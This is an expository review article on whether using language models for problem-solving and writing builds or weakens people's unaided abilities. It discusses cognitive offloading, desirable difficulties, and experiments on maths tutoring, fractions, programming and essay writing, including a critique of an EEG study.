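# Language models as cognitive prostheses: when help with thinking and writing builds the user's abilities and when it weakens them

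## What a cognitive prosthesis is and how its effects are measured

A cognitive prosthesis is an external aid that does part of a person's thinking, remembering or writing, whether or not the person could do it alone. For example, a phone calendar that sounds an alarm before a dental appointment does the remembering for its owner. Many people now use language models such as ChatGPT and Claude in the same way for harder work, including solving problems, drafting letters, tidying dictation and checking arguments. This help may build their abilities or weaken them, and nobody can tell which from the finished letter or solution.

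In rehabilitation, "cognitive prosthesis" usually means a device for someone with memory loss or a brain injury. *On cognitive artifacts* uses the idea more broadly, describing a coupling of mind and object so close that it "acts like a brain prosthesis" and giving ordinary calculating and measuring devices as examples. Cognitive scientists mostly use the term "cognitive artefacts", which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines as artificial devices designed to aid some mental process. Maps and multiplication tables are examples, and some philosophers consider such things extensions of the mind itself (the extended mind thesis).

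A scaffold is temporary help, such as training wheels on a child's bicycle, that a teacher or parent means to withdraw as the learner becomes able to work without it. A prosthesis can serve as a scaffold if someone takes it away in time, but most people keep using prostheses such as calendars.

Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task needs. A shopper who writes a grocery list, for example, no longer has to remember each item, but takes a small risk. "When you've offloaded something, you almost kind of mentally delete it," the psychologist Richmond told New Scientist, so a shopper who leaves the list at home may be worse off than if they had never written one.

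A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of human writing to predict which words come next. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers requests in ordinary language. A notebook only stores what its owner writes in it. A calculator carries out an operation, but the user has to work out which operation to use. A language model can take the problem as the user states it and write the plan, the intermediate steps and the finished paragraph. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that earlier technologies took over lower-order cognitive work, and that schools adapted by teaching the higher-order work that machines could not do. Learners can now hand over much of that work as well. In a set of 574,740 student conversations from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, students delegated creating (39.8 per cent) and analysing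 (30.2 per cent) far more than simpler operations.

### Effects with a technology and effects of it

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes two claims that people conflate when they say a tool makes its user smarter. Effects *with* a technology occur while the person and the machine work in partnership. Effects *of* a technology are the "cognitive residue", which is what the person retains and can use without the machine. The Spanish version of the paper, *Coparticipando en el conocimiento* (1992), illustrates both with an abacus. A skilled operator does better arithmetic with the abacus, and may later do better without it, having internalised the procedure. A clever word processor might likewise improve a student's essays and also teach principles that the student could apply on a plain typewriter, or it might only improve the essays.

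Salomon and colleagues took seriously the objection that the cognitive residue, the ability a person keeps after working with a machine, doesn't matter if the machine is always available. They distinguished a systemic view of ability, which judges what person and machine produce together, from an analytic view, which judges what the person contributes. On the systemic view, a novice doctor with a superb diagnostic program is a superb diagnostician, even if the doctor only types in data. They gave two reasons for still wanting the residue. Intelligent machines were far less common than pencil and paper, and even if they became as common, people would still face questions they had to settle in their own heads, such as what readers will make of an argument. The first reason has lost most of its force now that anyone with a phone can reach a language model. The second has lost some too, because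 people do put such questions to a model. The residue still seems to matter because somebody has to judge whether the model's answer is any good, and that judgement draws on the ability in question.

In an essay for Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, made a related distinction, but between the tools themselves. Complementary cognitive artefacts train their users. Expert abacus users, for example, eventually put the abacus aside and calculate with a mental model of it. Competitive cognitive artefacts, such as the mechanical calculator and satellite navigation, raise performance only while people have them. Without them, he writes, "we are no better than when we started". This is a weaker claim than saying that the tools make people less able, although Krakauer does worry about abilities that go unused. John Danaher, discussing the essay for the Institute for Ethics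 and Emerging Technologies (IEET), changed the definition to "no better (and possibly worse)". Researchers need different evidence to show that a tool erodes what its user already knew than to show that it fails to teach.

Danaher also doubts that two categories are enough and suspects a spectrum. His hard case is the notepad, since he thinks much better with one and never outgrows it, yet does not find that it thinks for him. Language models are even harder to classify. The same model can give one user a finished proof and respond to another with a question about what she has tried so far, so the model itself is not consistently complementary or competitive. The classification has to depend on the form of the help and what the user does with it.

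### Fan's notation

Fan gives each of these things its own symbol.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example: a student who writes essays with a model |
|---|---|---|
| *Z* | The assigned form of help | A model that gives hints and no finished text |
| *A* | The share of the cognitive work that the user actually does | The student plans and writes, but leaves the checking to the model |
| *Y* | The immediate output | The essay that the student hands in |
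| *K*₀ | Unaided ability before the period of use | An essay written alone in September |
| *K*₁ | Unaided ability after it | An essay written alone in December, on a new topic |
| Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀ | The change in unaided ability | The difference between the September and December marks |

*Z* ranges from direct answers, through hints and feedback, to evaluation of the user's own attempt. Calling *A* a "share" is a simplification, because Fan treats it as a profile over several functions: planning, generating, monitoring, verifying and correcting. Two users might each do half the work but perform quite different functions. *K*₀ and *K*₁ measure unaided ability, so users take the tests without the tool. These measures cover retention over time and transfer to new problems as well as immediate success.

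*Y* is assisted performance, so a rise in *Y* is not by itself evidence about *K*₁. The student and the model both contribute to the output, and a reader can't reliably tell from it who did what. If the company behind the model releases a better version, the student's essays can improve without any change in the student. Psychologists made the general point long before language models were in common use. *Learning versus performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change that supports later retention and transfer, and argues that performance during training is often an unreliable index of it. A student who crams can do well on the next day's test and remember little afterwards, and students may also be learning when their practice shows no visible progress.

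Research on language models has not always distinguished performance gains from learning. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, discuss a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure student "learning" but reported a large gain in "academic performance" (*g* = 0.7). This means that the average assisted student scored 0.7 standard deviations above the average unassisted one. Yan and colleagues think the gain probably reflects success on the immediate task, in which case it is a finding about *Y*. Asking users how much they have learned does not solve the problem either. *The generative paradox* (2026) cites two studies of logical reasoning, with 698 participants, in which AI help raised accuracy but participants substantially overestimated their own performance.

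### Forgone learning and skill loss

In an invented example, a learner takes an algebra test alone and scores 50 out of 100. She then practises with a language model for a few weeks and scores 80 while using it. On an equally hard final test without the model, she scores 55. A second learner also starts at 50, practises alone for the same number of hours, and reaches 65.

For the first learner, *K*₀ is 50, *Y* is 80, *K*₁ is 55 and Δ*K* is +5. For the second, Δ*K* is +15. The ten-point difference is forgone learning, meaning that the first learner improved less than she would have by practising without the tool. This assumes that the second learner is a fair guide to what she would have done. Skill loss means becoming worse than before using the tool. The first learner had none, because her final score was above 50.

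The 25-point fall from 80 to 55 is the figure most likely to mislead. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) defines "tool-removal cost" as the difference between performance with a tool and without it at a given moment, and warns that, despite its name, it measures neither skill loss nor psychological dependence. In the example, it is the 25 points the model adds on the day. If the model could also have raised the learner's score to 80 in the first week, it was adding 30 points at that time.

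Whether the tool appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. The first learner finished five points above a third who did no algebra and stayed at 50. Trattner gives a similar hypothetical case in which people judge whether claims are true. They later score 70 per cent unaided after practising either with or without an AI system, and 60 per cent after no further practice. The system therefore looks no better than ordinary practice but ten points better than no further practice. Had the model let the algebra learner finish her exercises in half the time, she might have gained more per hour than by practising without it, and some learners would accept a smaller total gain to save that time.

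Measuring skill loss also requires a comparison group, because people forget what they do not practise, with or without a model. A drop in score from 50 to 45 shows a loss of ability but not its cause. The two tests must also be equally hard, or the change in score may come from the questions.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing three medical terms for these outcomes: deskilling, or losing an ability one already has; never-skilling, or failing to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have built it; and mis-skilling, or learning a distorted version of a skill from a system's errors. Deskilling is the same as skill loss, and never-skilling is the extreme case of forgone learning, in which little or no skill forms. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, notes that there is still no direct evidence of never-skilling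 in clinical trainees. It conjectures that never-skilling is harder to see than deskilling because ordinary assessments have no earlier competence to compare it with. The algebra learner's record likewise wouldn't reveal forgone learning, because it shows only an improvement from 50 to 55.

The two harms, losing existing skills and failing to learn new ones, are risks at different stages. Fan distinguishes people whose capability in a domain has largely formed from those whose capability is still forming. Fan applies this distinction to a particular domain and moment, so the same person can be in both groups. A professional programmer who picks up an unfamiliar code library is a beginner with that library and could miss out on learning it, while their older skills could fade.

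### Effort, and the difficulty of assigning it

One explanation for why the first learner would learn less in the same hours is that the model removed effort that helps people learn. Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder and apparent progress slower, but often improve retention and transfer. Their later paper, *Introducing desirable difficulties into practice and instruction* (2023), lists the main ones: varying the conditions of practice, interleaving topics instead of finishing one before starting the next, spacing sessions out, and using tests in place of repeated presentation. For example, recalling a chapter with the book closed is harder than rereading it, but the retrieval helps the student remember the material. Fan applies this to language models, arguing that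 if retrieving, monitoring and correcting errors are part of how ability forms, an assistant that does these things by default removes opportunities to learn as well as effort.

Some difficulties defeat people instead of helping them learn. Fan notes that novices who get only reflective prompts often fail to act on them. Offloading can also make room for learning. Salomon and colleagues describe STELLA, a modelling program that spares students much of the memorising and lets them test hypotheses about ecological or economic systems that they could not otherwise have handled. Effort is worth preserving when it exercises an ability that the user wants to keep. For example, a calculator removes little of the practice that matters in a physics lesson, but nearly all of it in a lesson on long division.

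If this account is right, the user's own effort, *A*, matters most, but researchers cannot assign it. They can randomise the form of help, *Z*, by giving half the students direct answers and the other half hints, but each student decides how to use that help. One student may click through the hints until they add up to a solution, while another who is given the full answer works backwards through every step. Medical trials have the same problem when doctors assign prescriptions and patients decide whether to take the pills. Such a trial still gives a fair estimate of the effect of prescribing. Similarly, a trial that randomises *Z* gives a fair estimate of how offering that form of help affects Δ*K*, though it does not establish that the user's own effort produced the result.

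Comparing students within one group does not show whether their way of using the model affected how much they learned. Students who asked for explanations might learn more than those who asked for solutions, but they may also have been stronger or keener to begin with, and would perhaps have learned more with any tool. Of the experiments that Fan reviews, three randomised the form of help and none randomised the allocation of work, so Fan treats the claim that outcomes depend on who does the thinking as a strong and consistent candidate, but not yet established. Requiring an action is only a partial remedy because, as Trattner points out, making people choose a source before they see the verdict does not prove that they read the source. Fan proposes measuring *A* from records of the conversations, with human coders checking the classification, and trying designs that keep the interface fixed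 while prompting some users to do more of the work themselves.

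## Learning a skill with a model's help

Suppose a pupil has to work out (5/6 − 1/3) ÷ 2/5. On her own, she must rewrite the fractions with a common denominator, subtract, remember that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by it upside down, and check whether the result is sensible. If she asks a language model for the answer, she gets 5/4 and does none of this work. If she asks for a hint, the model may tell her to turn 1/3 into sixths and leave the rest to her. She could write down the same correct answer in all three cases, so the answer doesn't show how much she learned. To measure that, several teams of researchers have run experiments in which people practise first and then take a test alone.

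### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known of these experiments took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, divided them into three groups for maths sessions that made up about 15 per cent of the curriculum in each of three grades. There were four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In the sessions, pupils reviewed material their course had already covered.

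All three groups first worked on practice problems. The control group had only its notes and textbook. The second group also had GPT Base, a chat window that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included teachers' input and gave pupils hints instead of answers. All three groups later took an exam without any model.

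On the practice problems, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, who worked from a textbook, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group showed no detectable deficit. GPT Tutor therefore seems to have avoided most of the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than the control group, despite their much higher practice scores.

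The 17 per cent deficit compares the GPT Base pupils with other pupils rather than with their own earlier scores, so it shows that they learned less than the others, not that they lost skills they already had.

### Giving up sooner

A pupil who does badly in an exam may have learned less or tried less hard. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied effort as well as ability by letting people skip questions. They ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Participants were paid the same regardless of how many questions they got right, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so anyone who skipped a question had chosen not to try.

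In Experiment 1, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes. For the first 12, one group had a sidebar assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced the last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57 per cent of them and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

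Those averages leave out 49 people, which is a serious weakness. The researchers wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this filter by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, which probably left the control group with the stronger participants. By a rough calculation, if all 49 had scored zero on the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55 per cent, leaving no gap. That assumption is extreme, so some of the gap is probably real, but nobody can say how much.

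Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and designed Experiment 2 to remove it. They gave 667 new people three easy fraction problems before anyone had help, and excluded those who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This time they lost similar shares of the AI group (11.7 per cent) and the control group (12.9 per cent). They also gave the control group a sidebar too, with worked solutions to the three easy problems, and removed it before the test so that both groups had something taken away.

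The AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the control group 77 per cent. This difference of 0.20 standard deviations is less than half that in Experiment 1 (0.45), but it is the more trustworthy figure. The AI group also did worse among participants who had solved all three of the easy problems, at 78 per cent against 85. The evidence for an effect on giving up was weaker, since the AI group skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the control group 7 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.24).

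Experiment 3 tested reading comprehension. For each question, participants read two short texts and said how the second text's author would respond to the first. They answered five practice questions with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. Among the 168 people left after exclusions, the AI group got 76 per cent of these three right and the control group 89 per cent. The AI group skipped 8 per cent and the control group 1 per cent, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

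The reading result probably reflects less effort once the help was gone, rather than forgone learning or skill loss. Five multiple-choice questions teach an adult little about reading, so the AI group had little learning to forgo, and people don't become worse readers in a quarter of an hour. The lower scores on fractions probably reflect some forgone learning as well as some loss of effort. People do get better at fractions with practice, and the control group had already had to work through one of the three final problems without help during practice.

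Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Someone who has just watched a model finish problems in seconds may feel that solving one by hand takes too long. Someone who has not struggled through any problems has had no chance to learn that she can solve them. The experiments didn't test either explanation. Another possible reason is disappointment, because losing an assistant that knows every answer is worse than losing a sidebar of tips. The participants also had no stake in the result and took the test immediately, so the effect might disappear within an hour, or in an exam that mattered to them.

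### New material, and an opposite result

The pupils in Turkey and the adults doing fractions were practising things they had already met. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied professional software engineers who were learning a new library, a package of ready-made code with its own commands and concepts. Fan reports that engineers who had an AI assistant scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards (a difference of 0.74 standard deviations) and did not finish significantly faster. This is a clear case of forgone learning, because the engineers had no skill with the library to lose. The quiz did not measure whether their general programming ability suffered.

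Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited much longer before testing. He randomly assigned 120 business undergraduates to study artificial intelligence and machine learning either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group got 57.5 per cent right and the other group 68.5 per cent (a difference of 0.68 standard deviations). This again suggests forgone learning, although the ChatGPT group may have either learned less or learned as much and forgotten it faster. The reported statistics imply that the comparison includes only about 85 of the 120 students. If one group lost more of its weaker students, the gap would be misleading.

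Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. One group could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on their computers. The other group could use only ordinary web search, Wikipedia, the library website and a short introductory text that both groups received. Proctors watched both groups.

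Immediately afterwards, the students answered five multiple-choice questions without help. The control group got 56.3 per cent right, and the group with access to AI did 7.2 percentage points better, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, they all took a longer surprise test. The AI group was still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), although the evidence for this smaller lead is weaker (*p* = 0.068). Only about 70 per cent of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the immediate gain for those who used it was about 0.41 standard deviations.

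The Middlebury students without AI may have learned less than those with it, but they overestimated how much it would have helped them. When Contractor and Reyes asked them how much AI would have raised their scores on the second test, they guessed 25.5 percentage points on average, more than six times the actual effect.

### Why the results might differ

Cheating explains some of the gain at Middlebury, but probably not most of it. Students in the AI group broke the rules more often on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes calculate that this accounts for 17 to 22 per cent of the immediate effect. When they leave out everyone who admitted to breaking the rules, the effect falls from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. However, on the second test, a week later, nobody broke the rules and the AI group still did better.

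Time spent on the task is a more promising explanation. Students at Middlebury could not leave early, and both groups spent about 33 of the 35 minutes on the task. Those with AI moved about five per cent of their time from writing to reading and searching. At home, a student who saves ten minutes with ChatGPT can spend them on something else. In a study of Chinese secondary pupils that Contractor and Reyes describe, the pupils whose exam results suffered most from using AI were those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other pupils scored just as well. Dolan (2026) notes in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests* that such tools can speed up initial learning, so Barcaui's students may also have worked faster with ChatGPT. But time can't explain everything, because the software engineers saved no significant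 time with AI and still learned less.

The participants also had different reasons to learn. The Middlebury students knew a test was coming, and every correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. The adults doing fractions had no such incentive, and Barcaui's students did not know about their final test.

Contractor and Reyes built a simple mathematical model of how AI could affect a student's work on an essay. The student divides her effort between research and writing. Both add to her knowledge, and writing also produces the essay. If AI tutors her, each minute of research teaches her more, so she does more of it. If AI writes the essay for her, her own work no longer improves it, so she has less reason to research or write. Whether she lets AI write the essay depends on how good its version is and how much she cares about knowing the subject. If this is right, the same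 chatbot could help a class that expects to need the knowledge and harm a class that only needs something to hand in.

The kind of task may matter too. In the fraction experiments, the AI did the same task that people were later tested on. At Middlebury, ChatGPT could write the essay, but the test covered facts and mechanisms, which students could learn by reading ChatGPT's explanations. This difference would explain most of the pattern, but not the result for Barcaui's students, who were also learning about a subject and still did worse. None of these experiments varied time, incentives and type of task separately, so it's not clear how much each contributes.

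The harmful results are also less typical than their prominence suggests. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomised experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many experiments in this field use specially designed tutors or restricted chatbots, so this average is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary ChatGPT on learning. But it does mean the 17 per cent deficit in Turkey should not be taken as the normal effect of learning with AI.

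### Whether direct answers are to blame

A common reading of this research is that direct answers harm learning and hints do not. Experiment 2 by Liu and colleagues seems at first to support this strongly. After the test, they asked the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant.

| How people practised | Number of people | Problems solved alone | Problems skipped | Change in solve rate since the easy problems |
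|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Took hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Had the assistant but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who took hints did 11 points better than people who took answers, but they chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the hints may not have caused the difference. In the table, people who ignored the assistant beat the control group by 12 points, even though both groups practised alone. The assistant can hardly have caused that gap, since almost none of the people who ignored it sent more than a message or two. The most likely explanation is that people who turn down answers are keener or better at fractions to begin with. This could also explain the 11-point gap between hints and answers.

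Liu and colleagues point out that all these groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start, but they also warn that the comparison is not necessarily causal. Those three one-step fraction problems are a poor measure of ability and an even worse measure of how hard someone is willing to work for a fixed payment. The comparison between hint users and the control group, who did about equally well, has a similar problem, because hint users might have done even better without the assistant if they were unusually motivated.

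Of all the results in these experiments, the 11-point fall among people who took answers comes closest to showing skill loss. It is a change in the same people's scores, and the control group's score barely moved. However, two of the three final problems took more steps than any of the easy ones, so the two tests weren't equally hard. People can also score lower because they have stopped trying, even if they still know how to divide fractions.

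The other evidence about styles of use has the same weakness. Fan reports that software engineers who engaged with the AI's output kept more of their learning than those who delegated the work, but the engineers had chosen how to use it. Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and sort them by type. A week later, students who had worked with ChatGPT, mainly by asking for explanations, were 0.24 standard deviations ahead of the control group, while those who had ChatGPT do the work for them were 0.24 behind. The second group made up only 9 per cent of AI users, or about six people, and its deficit could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.54). Students who did both were 0.28 ahead, which would be unexpected if having ChatGPT write some of the text were harmful in itself.

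The Turkish pupils were randomly assigned to GPT Base or GPT Tutor, which avoids this problem. Contractor and Reyes estimate that pupils with GPT Tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in the exam than pupils with GPT Base. But the tools differed in more than hints. The GPT Tutor group also scored far higher in practice. Withholding answers alone should have given them lower practice scores than pupils with GPT Base, who could copy, so the teachers' input probably also made GPT Tutor's help more accurate or easier to use.

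Contractor and Reyes found five other experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards doing more of the thinking themselves, with methods ranging from written guidance to a requirement to take notes. Counting the Turkish experiment, four of the six raised later test scores, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the two that did not, written guidance got students to paste in fewer questions but left their exam scores unchanged, which suggests that pasting in questions was not what had held them back.

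Seeing a full solution does not always prevent learning either. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received maths help written by ChatGPT, which drew on worked solutions, had learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who received no help. The control group in the fraction experiments also saw solutions, because the correct one appeared after each wrong answer. But by then they had made their own attempt, whereas someone who types "answer?" sees the solution without trying first. Whether the learner tries first may therefore matter more than whether the help is a hint or an answer. This is still a conjecture, though it would fit what psychologists know about desirable difficulties.

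### Records from several years of use

Most of these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks. To study longer periods, researchers have to rely on records from learning platforms, which cover many more people but do not show who used AI.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of problem on ALEKS, an online maths platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, which employs four of the five authors. Students can copy a word problem into a chatbot and get the answer in seconds. Graph problems are much harder to hand over because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

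In 3.2 million records of students working on problems between 2015 and 2025, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3 per cent in high school and 9.0 per cent in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5 (ages ten and eleven). In the placement tests that colleges use to assign students to maths courses, students also sped up on word problems, but only when no proctor was present. This is good, though indirect, evidence that students were using chatbots.

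The evidence about learning is much thinner. It comes from 6,698 answers to questions that the platform inserted at random into proctored placement tests. Over the same eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a fall of this size would take a student from 60 per cent right to about 53 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall of 2 to 44 per cent.

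In tests without a proctor, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues treat this reversal as strong evidence that AI caused the decline in the proctored tests, because a change in the curriculum or the students would have affected both kinds of test alike. But the two results could have separate causes. Students who used chatbots during unproctored tests would have scored higher on them whatever had happened to their learning. Something else, such as weaker reading skills, could have lowered their proctored scores, while copying hid the same weakness in the unproctored tests. The records begin only in mid-2020, during the pandemic, so there is little to show what was normal before.

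If AI did cause the decline, it is a case of forgone learning. The researchers compared students who took the test in different years, so they can say that later students did worse on word problems than earlier ones, but not that any individual student got worse. They also took the study times and the test answers from different groups of students, so they cannot show that the same students who rushed their practice later did badly.

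*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 individuals on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, using records from 2018 to 2025. The records do not show who used AI, so Yao looked for traces it would probably leave in practice sessions: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries to fix mistakes. Programmers who had simply improved could leave some of the same traces, and the shift towards this style of practice did not coincide closely with the release of either GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, or ChatGPT.

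Among most users, those whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in this style of practice was associated with about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6 per cent of the average gain over the period. Yao calls this "erosion", but defines the word as skill failing to form rather than existing skill being lost. Codeforces ratings are also relative, so someone whose rating rises slowly may be improving steadily while others improve faster. The site's contests have no proctors, so some people may have used AI in them, which makes the ratings an imperfect measure of unaided ability.

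However, Yao found no significant link between AI-style practice and slower improvement among finalists in two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Both hold their finals in person and allow no AI. Among ICPC finalists who had taken up competitive programming since Copilot's release, those who had moved further towards AI-style practice tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though the evidence for this is borderline (*p* = 0.055).

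Yao's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and only the second group get through qualifying rounds where AI is banned. He describes an experiment with patent lawyers that may show the same split. Junior lawyers who had used an AI drafting tool for three months did no better on average than the control group in a later task without it, but more of them did very well and more did badly.

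Yao's data do not show how people come to be one kind or the other. Some may be more inclined to do their own thinking, in which case the contests only identify them. Others may practise properly because they know they will have to perform without AI, like the Middlebury students who knew a test was coming. In that case, telling learners in advance that they will be tested without AI could change how they use it.

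## Drafting: what happens when the model writes the text

Writing combines several jobs, so a writer can hand over only some of them to a model, whereas someone who types "answer?" into a chatbot hands over the whole fraction problem. A resident writing a letter to object to a new car park has to find reasons, put them in order, turn them into sentences and revise the letter. A model can do any of these jobs, and which ones it does affects what the resident understands and can write alone afterwards.

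### The jobs inside writing

Models help writers find ideas much faster. In *Writing Is Not Thinking* (2026), the economist Johan Fourie imagines an author with 40 hours to find the best version of an argument. If each version takes seven hours to write and one to check against the evidence, she can examine five. If a model cuts the writing to one hour, she can examine twenty, although she still has to do all the checking. But versions from one model tend to resemble each other, so twenty of them are less useful than twenty independent attempts. People also copy what they have just seen. Fourie cites a 1991 experiment in which engineers who saw an example design reproduced its flaws, even after explicit warnings about them.

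The order of the points is part of the argument. A history that describes a factory's closure just before a rise in crime leads readers to infer that the closure caused the rise. A model can produce three outlines in seconds, but a writer who accepts one may also accept the causal claims its order implies. Fourie therefore counts ordering and emphasis as part of the author's judgement. The main experiments on writing with AI do not separate ordering and emphasis from other writing tasks, so they do not measure what writers lose by leaving these choices to a model.

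Models most clearly help with putting points into sentences, especially for people writing in a second language. Fourie describes a researcher who needs three hours to write a page of English that a native speaker writes in one. He also cites a survey across eight countries of researchers with one publication in English. Rejections that blamed the author's English were about two and a half times as common among researchers from countries with middling or poor English as among native speakers. A model can remove most of this disadvantage without changing the research, but the writer gets less practice in English and sometimes loses her own voice.

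Revising can mean fixing commas or changing one's mind. Fourie cites research in which writers revised more often when word processors made editing easier, but more of their revisions didn't change the meaning. A model can give many writers criticism they would otherwise never get. One student in *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025), who had feedback from both AI and classmates, said, "Revision was just editing; now I see it as critical reconstruction." That is encouraging, but it is the student's own impression, not a test of unaided writing.

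### Whether composing produces thought

The main argument against having a model write the draft is that people work out what they think by writing. A councillor may feel sure that the town museum should be free for everyone and that tourists should pay for its upkeep. She may not notice the conflict until she tries to put both ideas in one sentence. The economist McCloskey argued in 1985 that authors discover the details of an argument only by writing it out, and often find a fundamental flaw in it as they do so. On this view, someone who receives a finished draft misses the understanding that normally comes from writing it.

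Fourie cites two reviews that give this some support. Across 86 studies, people who generated material themselves remembered it better than people who read it, by about 0.40 standard deviations. But most of those studies used simple verbal material, and the advantage shrank as the material became more complex. Across 56 school experiments, writing about science, social studies or maths improved learning by about 0.30 standard deviations. Neither review shows which part of writing helps, so they can't settle whether a writer must produce every sentence herself to benefit.

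Fourie thinks she need not. He accepts that writing helps to form thought, but separates the work of producing good sentences from the work of first putting a problem into words. An author can hand over a large share of the sentences (*d*<sub>L</sub>) while keeping nearly all of the first formulation (a low *d*<sub>R</sub>). He describes the effect on her later judgement with an equation, slightly simplified here:

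*J*<sub>next</sub> = (1 − δ)*J*<sub>now</sub> + *L*(*g*, *r*, *v*, *f*)

*J* is her judgement, which Fourie proposes to measure by how well she performs on new problems without the tool. A fraction δ of it fades through disuse, and she replenishes it by learning, *L*, from four activities: generating her own account (*g*), revising (*r*), verifying claims (*v*) and getting feedback (*f*). *g* falls if the model formulates the problem, but need not fall if the model only rewrites an account she has already reached. In that case, the model's criticism may even increase *r* and *f*. The equation makes the claim precise but does not prove it, and Fourie says the four activities are a modelling choice, not an estimate.

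McCloskey's best reply would be that content and expression can't be separated so neatly, since looking for the right word can change the claim. Fourie concedes part of this. His separation works well for describing a settled method but badly for an original argument about unclear evidence, which is also where he most wants authors to write their own account first. The two therefore recommend nearly the same practice for different reasons. Fourie himself used models more freely than readers might expect. He discloses that he used several to draft and revise the paper and for mathematical derivations.

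### Brain activity during writing

In a much-publicised experiment, writers' brains seemed to show the downside of letting a model draft for them. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 54 students in three groups of 18. In each of three sessions, the students had 20 minutes to write a short essay on a question such as whether we should always think before we speak. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google without AI answers, and the third used no tools.

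The students wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which record the tiny voltage changes that brain activity produces at the scalp. The researchers measured connectivity, the statistical links between signals at different electrodes, and reported that it was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

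Eighteen students returned for a fourth session, in which they swapped conditions and wrote on a topic they had written about before. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, and their brain connectivity rose, but not to the level of students who had worked without tools from the start. Those who had written alone now used ChatGPT, and they showed better recall and more widespread brain activity than earlier ChatGPT users had. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that relying on a model may build up a "cognitive debt".

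Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Commentary* that the paper claims more than its data can support. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. At the more usual 80 per cent, the same calculation still gives roughly 100. Some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group.

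They also object to the analysis. The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, and with so many tests, some will look significant by chance. Their paper mentions a correction for this but does not clearly explain how they applied it. One passage about the fourth session also reports that the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the other group, but the discussion reports the opposite.

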